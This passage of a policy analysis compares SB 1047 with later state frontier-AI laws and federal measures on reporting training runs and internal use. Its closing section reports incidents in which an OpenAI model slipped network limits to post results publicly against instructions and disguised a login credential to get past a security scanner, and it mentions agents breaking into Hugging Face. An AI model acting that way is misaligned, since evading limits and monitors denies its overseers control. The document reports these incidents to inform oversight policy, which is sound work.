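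thezvi did not believe that Newsom wanted a broader bill, since he had earlier warned that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect". thezvi suspected industry lobbying or political ambition instead, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who also blamed lobbyists. Neither offered direct evidence of Newsom's motives. Piper's more useful point was that exempting cheaper models makes it easier for small businesses to enter the market, which is a good reason for a size test even if some small models are dangerous.

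### The setting in which a model is deployed

Newsom's third argument was that SB 1047 imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The idea behind this is sensible, because a small model that helps run an electrical grid can do more damage through an ordinary mistake than a large one that answers questions about late parcels. A law about such mistakes should take into account where companies use their models.

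SB 1047 addressed a different danger, that a model might be able to cause a catastrophe if someone stole it, misused it or lost control of it. A customer-service model might be able to help an attacker break into the power grid, even if its owner uses it only to track parcels. The bill placed its duties on the model's developer and did not set separate requirements for each basic function.

A regulator also cannot apply a test based on deployment while a model is in training, because the model is not yet operating in a hospital or power plant or making decisions about anyone. It may have learned from sensitive data, but that reveals little about whether it could help someone build a weapon. A thief who copies the weights will decide where to use them. By the time a regulator could apply the test, it would be too late to require the developer to secure the weights or prepare a shutdown.

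The same problem continues after training if the company never deploys the model. Lawmakers could partly solve it by treating a developer's own research as a high-risk setting, which would cover internal use. But then they would be regulating use within the company, much as SB 1047 did, and the duty would still begin only when that use began. They could instead ask companies before training how they intend to use the model, but companies change their plans, and one that didn't intend to deploy its model would have nothing to declare.

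### The demand for evidence

Finally, Newsom argued that rules must be based on evidence and an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and to California agencies studying threats to the state's infrastructure.

Researchers can study how capabilities grow without waiting for a disaster, so he was not asking to wait for one. Lofgren's point about immature testing supports him. But the companies that build the newest models hold much of the evidence about them, and a company that keeps a model to itself has little reason to share its test results. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to record their tests, hire auditors and report incidents. It makes more sense to demand good evidence before banning a technology than before requiring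 companies to collect and preserve that evidence.

### Whether the veto was justified

Newsom could have made a better case for the veto by starting with timing. In September 2024, no model was known to have crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The federal reporting duty was still in force, and the Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports. California could therefore have taken another year to improve the bill without leaving the federal government uninformed.

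SB 1047 needed more work because it had gaps on low-cost fine-tuning, records of internal models and the timing of audit standards. A governor who supported the bill's aims could have vetoed it and asked for a better version.

But SB 1047's preparatory duties could work only if they were in place before companies began the next generation of training runs, because by the time a model crossed the threshold, the stage they covered would have passed. The legislature could also have fixed most of the drafting mistakes by amending the law in 2025, before the first audits were due. The federal reporting duty was a weak reason for delay because a new president could end it by signing an order, as Trump did less than four months after the veto.

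There was a reasonable case for a year's delay, but a stronger one for signing the bill and then amending it. According to Fortune (2024), however, Newsom wanted future legislation to focus on AI deployed in high-risk environments, and he proposed a task force led by Li to develop new guardrails. He did not ask for the same duties in a better-drafted bill, so a legislature that followed his proposal could have fixed every drafting mistake in SB 1047 and still left out the duties that applied before training.

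## Which training-stage duties later state laws restored

Exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed another bill by Senator Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York and Illinois then passed laws modeled on it. None of the three laws requires a developer to finish a safety plan, build a shutdown mechanism or reach a set level of security before it starts training. They cover models that a company keeps for its own use, mainly by requiring the company to describe how it handles the risks.

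### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, quotes the report at length. The group was mostly concerned with what governments do not know. It compared AI developers, who know the most about their own models, to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It recommended disclosure, independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It suggested using compute thresholds at most as an easy first filter. It more firmly supported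 oversight of internal testing as well as of released products, because a capable system might learn to get around its overseers.

Wiener said that SB 53 drew on these recommendations. He probably also had a practical reason to follow them. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and it would have been hard for Newsom to raise the same objection to a bill that required companies to provide evidence. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. It mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, as something collective safety will partly depend on.

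The new law resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal for published safety plans and penalties for dishonesty about them, but it leaves liability after a catastrophe to existing law.

The July draft required companies to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Wiener had also agreed to add three duties:

- to disclose whether the company could fully shut down a model it controlled
- to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain danger thresholds that the company had set
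- to undergo annual audits, starting in 2030

The bill took its final form on September 5, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the enacted text contains none of these provisions. Losing the notice about thresholds mattered most for training, because a model can cross a threshold long before release.

### The duties compared

New York's law was signed in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's code page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the California and New York laws. In October 2026, only California's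 law was in force.

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53, the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "In part" means the law addresses the subject but requires less than SB 1047 did, or requires it later.

| Duty in SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
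|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocol before training, § 22603(a)(3) | In part: § 22757.12(a) | In part: § 1421(1) | In part: Sec. 10(a), from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability, § 22603(a)(2) | No | No | No |
| Security of weights during training, § 22603(a)(1) | In part: § 22757.12(a)(7) | In part: § 1421(1)(g) | In part: Sec. 10(a)(7), from 2028 |
| Assessment before internal use, § 22603(b)(1) | In part: § 22757.12(a)(4), (a)(10), (d) | In part: §§ 1421(1)(d), (j), 1422(2) | In part: Sec. 10(a)(4), (a)(10), (e) |
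| Ban on use at unreasonable risk, § 22603(c) | No | No | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, § 22603(g) | In part: § 22757.13(c), 15 days | In part: § 1422(3), 72 hours | In part: Sec. 15(c), 72 hours |
| Independent audit, § 22603(e) | No | No | Yes: Sec. 10(d), from 2028 |
| Customer checks by cluster operators, § 22604 | No | No | No |

All three laws keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and expressly count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, along with the original training run. The Commerce Department's proposed rule had left open whether that later training counted.

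Most of the duties in the table fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This revenue test replaces SB 1047's condition that training cost more than $100 million. Revenue is a poor test for a model in training, because a new laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety plan. SB 1047 would have covered that laboratory. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

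### A framework with no deadline before training

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. SB 1047 required developers to finish their protocol before training began, but SB 53 does not tie the framework to the start of a training run. A company becomes a frontier developer only once it has "initiated the training" of a sufficiently large model, so a company planning its first such run has no framework duty yet. The difference in timing is small for the leading companies, since they need a framework for their existing models and it must apply to new ones too.

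The difference in content matters more. The company doesn't have to say in its framework which test results would lead it to pause a run, whereas SB 1047 required the protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. The subject in the framework that is closest to training is the security of "unreleased model weights", which should include the weights of a half-trained model. But the company only has to describe its practices and then follow them. California can fine it for falling short of what it described, but not for describing weak security. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which should make a vague framework easier to challenge, but the state sets no minimum standard either.

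A company can also lower its own standards, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 set the same 30-day deadline but still required the amended protocol to meet the standard of reasonable care.

The new laws are stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047's civil penalties for unsafe conduct depended on harm or an imminent risk, while SB 53 allows a fine as soon as a large developer breaks its own framework, even if nobody has stolen or misused anything. But the fines are small compared with SB 1047's caps of 10% and 30% of the cost of training compute. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The new laws also don't expressly allow the attorneys general to seek an injunction against unsafe training or use.

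### Reports on internal use

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

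None of this is due before training, and the laws do not clearly require an assessment before a model's first use. In the earlier example, a company's engineers start using a new model on November 3, 2026. If the company is a large developer and sends its SB 53 summaries at the end of each quarter, the state will first read about the model on December 31, eight weeks after the engineers started using it and four weeks after SB 1047's deadline for a statement of compliance. The summary will cover the model only if the company has assessed it by then.

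The word "extensively" adds to the uncertainty. A company could give a model to 20 researchers and argue that this is not extensive use, even if the researchers let the model change the code that trains its successor.

The duty to send a summary of "any" assessment does not require a company to carry one out. That obligation has to come from the company's framework. In Illinois, this appears to leave a one-year gap, because most of the law takes effect in January 2027 but the framework requirement starts in 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The section on summaries has no delayed date, so during 2027 a company would have to send Illinois summaries of any assessments it made, but Illinois would not require it to make them.

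Under the final law, the summaries are confidential, and only state staff with a specific need to know may read them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had supported publishing these assessments because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. A company must publish a report on an individual model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party, so no public report is due for a model that stays inside the company.

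For a model that stays inside the company, the quarterly summaries are still an improvement on SB 1047, which arguably required only one statement of compliance. Officials could use the summaries to see how the company's reliance on the model grows, if the company keeps reassessing it.

### Fewer incidents to report

New York and Illinois restored SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. All three states require a company to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a shorter deadline than SB 1047 set.

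The table entry is "in part" because the new laws cover fewer incidents than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The new laws require a report of unauthorized access to the weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", a condition that the July draft of SB 53 did not include. If a thief copies a half-trained model and nobody has yet been hurt, the company generally doesn't have to report it. That defeats much of the purpose of reporting, since officials can help most before the thief uses the weights.

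Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if it causes death or injury. The provision most relevant to training covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It does not require death or injury, so a developer might have to report such deception during a training run. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exception is reasonable because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid testing for deception.

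### The Illinois audit

The working group considered third-party assessment essential, partly because developers do not fully understand their models' risks. California requires a company's framework to describe its use of third parties but does not require an audit. New York's final law dropped the audit requirement that had been in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

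From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The audit can cover unreleased models because it includes the developer's framework and the summaries of its internal-use assessments. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have had to consider whether the developer's precautions amounted to reasonable care.

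Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request the full one. Illinois requires a company to keep the full report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which sets no clear period for a model that the company never deploys. SB 1047's retention rule had the same flaw.

### The duties that no state restored

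None of the three laws prohibits a company from using a model internally when that use poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company whose assessment finds such a risk must give the state a summary of the assessment and follow its own framework. If the framework permits the use, the company can continue, and these laws give the officials who read the summary no power to stop it.

No state requires a developer to be able to shut down a training run. A developer might include a shutdown procedure in its framework as part of its response to critical incidents, and would then have to follow it. Cloud companies have no duty to ask customers what they are training or to be able to shut down the machines those customers use. Officials therefore lose an independent source of information about developers that fail to report.

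### A filing before training

New York and Illinois added one duty that can apply before training starts. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in either state without a current disclosure statement. A company would need to file the statement before starting its first large training run, because it becomes a frontier developer and begins developing the model on the same day.

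The statement is closer to a business registration than to a safety plan. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and does not have to mention a particular training run. The company renews it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which adds up to $35,000 over a five-week training run, plus any unpaid share of the state's administrative costs.

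Both states can require more information in the statement, and New York's new AI office can also adopt further reporting rules "to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could probably use these powers to require notice of planned training runs, unless Congress overrides the state laws first. The statute's examples, such as information after an incident, do not include planned runs, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. A harder limit to overcome is that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in California would have nothing to report to New York until it released the model there.

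## What the federal government can learn about training runs since January 2025

Under the new state laws, developers send disclosure statements and risk summaries to state officials. Since January 20, 2025, no general federal rule has required a developer to report that it is training a large model. Federal officials mostly learn about a model when its developer shows it to them shortly before release, or after something has gone wrong.

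### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded many of Biden's orders at once. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 told senior White House officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

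It makes little practical difference whether the Commerce Department formally withdrew its proposed rule on quarterly reports or just abandoned it, because a proposed rule binds nobody. The bureau had written the rule to carry out section 4.2, which was revoked on January 20, 2025.

Neither of Trump's orders mentioned companies' answers to the January 2024 survey. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act still protected them, because the confidentiality rule is in the statute. But the answers would have lost most of their value quickly, since they described companies' plans as of early 2024.

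An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not change the underlying statute. The Commerce Department kept its section 705 power and could, in principle, have sent AI developers a new survey the next day, if it could connect the questions to national defense.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act, however, including section 705, were due to end on September 30, 2025 unless Congress extended them. The Pentagon evidently thought the Act was still usable after that date, because Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. Congress extends these powers for limited periods, so a president who wanted to require the reports again would need an extension to be in force.

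### Grok 3

On February 17, 2025, four weeks after the revocation, Elon Musk's xAI announced Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the order's threshold.

xAI could not have done all that training in four weeks. If its chips reached 40% of their peak speed, it would have needed about 480,000 Nvidia H100s:

4.6 × 10^26 ÷ 2.42 million seconds = 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second

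1.9 × 10^20 ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10^14) = about 480,000 chips

The run would have taken about four and a half months on 100,000 H100s, the number xAI announced when it opened its Memphis data center in 2024, and more than two months even on twice as many. Most of the training must therefore have happened while the order was in force.

The order's reporting requirements covered xAI's plan for the run, the security of the training process, the custody of the weights and the results of any red-team tests. It was less clear whether they covered the cluster. At 989 trillion operations per second each, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19, about 1% below the order's threshold. The same chips are roughly twice as fast at lower precision, and the order did not specify which precision to use. Once xAI doubled the cluster, it would have passed the threshold at either precision.

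The Commerce Department had never set up a system for receiving ongoing reports on training runs. Its only survey came before the Memphis cluster opened, so if xAI received it, the company could have described little more than an early plan. If the quarterly reporting rule had been in force by October 2024, xAI would have had to notify the bureau on October 15 and again on January 15, 2025. Officials would have known about the run and could have asked how xAI was protecting it. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 five days later would have ended the duty before the company had to hand over test results for the finished model.

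Grok 3 is therefore a good example of a model the order was meant to cover, but the revocation only partly explains the missing information. The slow rulemaking had already left officials without a regular way to get it.

### The testing agreements

Before the revocation, the government could also get information through agreements that the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements let the institute receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

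Under this arrangement, government testers see a model after its main training, when the company is preparing to release it. The companies entered the agreements voluntarily. The wording does not fit a model that a company never intends to release well, because it describes access before public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

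Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the renamed institute "a bit player" in current debates and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful. The institute's small size and limited power restrict how much testing it can do, even when companies are willing to cooperate.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. In it, he directed national security and cyber officials to develop classified benchmarks (standardized tests) of what a model can do in cyber operations. The results would determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term unrelated to SB 1047's "covered model".

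The order asks developers to let the government examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come even later. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the examination.

The administration had considered something stronger. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had floated an approval system like the one for new medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted. In the final order, Trump stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

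That clause would not have prevented a reporting duty, because a company can report a training run without asking permission for it. But mandatory reporting would have needed a legal basis. According to an analysis in Just Security, a legal and policy forum, the order invokes no statute, and courts would quickly block a permit system without one. Biden's order had relied on the Defense Production Act, though its legal argument may have had weaknesses.

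Under EO 14409, the government can get access to a model months after it would have heard about the training run under the proposed quarterly rule. In the earlier example, a company decides in March 2026 to train a model, trains it from September 1 to October 6 and has its engineers using it from November 3. Under the quarterly rule, the government would have heard about the run on April 15, 2026. Under EO 14409, if the company plans to give the model to trusted partners on February 1, 2027, and offers the full 30 days, the government gets access on January 2, nearly three months after training ended and two months after the engineers began using the model. If the company decides to keep the model to itself, the 30-day period never begins.

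The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The benchmarks also measure only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order covered biological weapons and self-replication too.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to work out the details of the voluntary system. They finished in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish the result. The network's September follow-up, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, found that the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare on October 13, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework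 covers and who has access to it.

The framework's secrecy is a practical problem for developers as well as the public. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small developers cannot prepare for the review if only their larger competitors have read its terms.

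Some critics doubt that the system is voluntary at all. Conner, who is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His main evidence is what happened soon after Trump signed the order:

- June 12: the Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cuts off public access to them.
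- June 26: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and explains that the government asked it to.
- July 8: Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release.

The criticism comes from both the left and the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the program as an involuntary approval system in practice.

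The argument is persuasive for models that companies want to sell. A developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its customers has a strong reason to agree to a request for early access. But the government's leverage in June was its ability to interrupt a release, which matters much less to a company that is still training a model or wants it only for its own engineers. If the pressure affects such models at all, it may encourage companies to keep them internal for longer.

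### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX AI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from another firm, lists the four commitments:

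- controls during training and deployment that track cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- outside auditors who assess the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

Of these arrangements, only the accord expressly covers training. Its controls should also apply to a model that the company never releases, since they begin before the company has to decide about release. However, the audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government that a training run has started or what the auditors found.

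Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more optimistic, suggesting that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break public promises. The commission could probably do this if a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It would have more trouble with a promise of "robust internal controls", because the accord does not define "robust". Cato also praises the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors without government licensing, although a company could use it to choose a lenient one.

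Sanger compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that many of the same companies made to Biden in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told him the Biden administration knew pledges "would not be enough" and therefore followed them with the executive order. Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could warn about development work. This would be an improvement if the experts could take their concerns to the government, but Baker Botts's list of the commitments mentions auditors but not embedded experts, so Sanger may have been describing a separate promise.

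The Federal Trade Commission can already demand information from AI companies. In the autumn of 2026 it was investigating several of them over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expected it to compel testimony and documents. Those demands could cover a model in training or internal use if it was relevant to the investigation. But an investigation examines conduct that has already caused concern, so it is a poor way to learn about upcoming training runs.

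The table compares these channels with the duty that Trump revoked.

| Channel | When the government learns of a model | Binding on the company? | Covers a model never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | During planning and training, once the Commerce Department asked | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI testing agreements | Before and after public release | No, companies joined voluntarily | Not clearly |
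| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No, though the government has applied pressure | No review period begins without a release |
| August 2026 framework | Unpublished | Officially voluntary | Unpublished |
| White House accord | No report to the government required | No | Yes, but reports go to the board |
| Trade Commission investigation | Usually after a problem | Yes, for compulsory demands | Possibly |

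### Access compared with reports

Supporters of the newer approach can argue that the government learns more by testing a model than by reading about it. Under Biden's order, officials depended on the company to choose the tests and report the results honestly. Government testers with access to a model can ask different questions and follow up on surprising results. A developer also cannot train its model to pass classified tests it has never seen.

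The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark that can detect dangerous abilities "a sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service says companies taking part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. In principle, the Commerce Department could have asked about some of this in 2024, but answers on a form are harder to check than a model that officials can run.

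This is a good argument for testing, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to companies. A longer version of the NYU essay, in Just Security, criticizes the administration for being unwilling to make the review mandatory. A voluntary system also lets the company choose when the government sees the model, and under EO 14409 the company can wait until a month before release. That is too late to improve security during training. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights in October, even an excellent test in January would only show officials how dangerous the stolen model is.

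From August 2024 until the revocation of Executive Order 14110, the government had both testing agreements and a legal basis for demanding reports. The two would have worked well together. Testers may have only 30 days with a model, and advance notice of a large training run gives them time to hire specialists and prepare questions.

Both approaches create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that, under EO 14409, federal systems would hold sensitive details of models and cyber threats. Critics had raised the same concern about the reports Biden required. Direct access to a model may be even more sensitive than a description of how its developer protects it.

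### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want to replace the voluntary arrangements with law. The proposal closest to Biden's and California's measures began as a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered frontier models and subjects ranging from workforce training to international standards, and would have restricted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

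On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous models.

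The heavier duties would fall on "large" developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and undergo an annual audit. The framework would have to cover decisions to use a model internally and the security of unreleased weights. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would have the department set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so describing weak security might not be enough to comply.

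The bill does not require notice of a planned training run. A company already in the "large" group would have a framework in place when it started a new run, but a company that had just qualified would have at least 90 days to write one. A company would have to publish a report on a model only when it deployed the model to others.

The government could still learn about a model earlier than that. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents, including any unauthorized access to a model's weights. The state laws generally require a report of such access only if someone dies or is injured, so the federal requirement would restore much of what SB 1047 had required.

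The biggest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization could inspect unredacted records at any time, presumably including those of a run in progress. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

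The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's "development, deployment, or internal use". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding of risk. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. A developer that violated the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 gave an official the power to halt a training run directly, although a California judge could have issued an injunction.

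The definitions might not cover a model that is still in training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, the same wording that made it unclear when Biden's reporting duty began. It must also be "made available or used" in commerce, which a half-finished model arguably is not. Since the emergency power expressly covers development, a court would have good reason to read the definition as including models still in training, but fixing the wording first would be simple.

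### The bill after the midterm elections

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House sent the bill first to its Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for the committee to take it up in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam also wanted to add provisions on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

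Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. The July version would have blocked states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

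Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. The Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

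### Other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would bring back a narrower form of SB 1047's shutdown duty. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others, with at least $500 million in revenue the year before. It would therefore not cover a new model in training, which has no revenue from the previous year, or a model kept inside the company, which never earns any.

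Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill aims to have companies show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which suggests that release will be an important trigger for the bill's requirements. The sponsors were still working on the text in November.

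A much stricter proposal from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would pause large training runs. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would prohibit companies from training or fine-tuning models of at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Reporting would matter much less during the pause, but the department would still need a way to detect secret training.

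Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term catastrophic risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November 30 blog post. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

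In 2024 Anthropic opposed letting California penalize a developer over an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred. The review Amodei now proposes would begin even earlier than SB 1047's assessment, which was due after training. It would have to be a forecast, but it could examine the developer's security, its testing plans and what its previous model could do. Amodei also revealed, though no federal rule required him to, that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

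Other proposals concern how companies use AI to build AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that developers disclose such use to the federal government. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. In 2024, MIRI asked the Commerce Department to collect similar information in the quarterly reports, which never began.

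## The 2026 incidents during training and testing, checked against both measures

Several times in 2026, during training, testing or internal use, OpenAI's models broke through limits the company had set. Neither Biden's reporting duty nor SB 1047 was in force, so any account of how they would have applied has to assume that the Commerce Department had finalized its rule on quarterly reports, that SB 1047 had become law as passed, and that the models were large enough to be covered by both. OpenAI's blog posts on the incidents do not give the models' training compute.

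### Four events and who decided what followed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and that a limited group inside the company was using under monitoring. During one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It got around the network limits and posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions suggested. In another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post. The post gives no dates for the incidents and does not mention telling any government.

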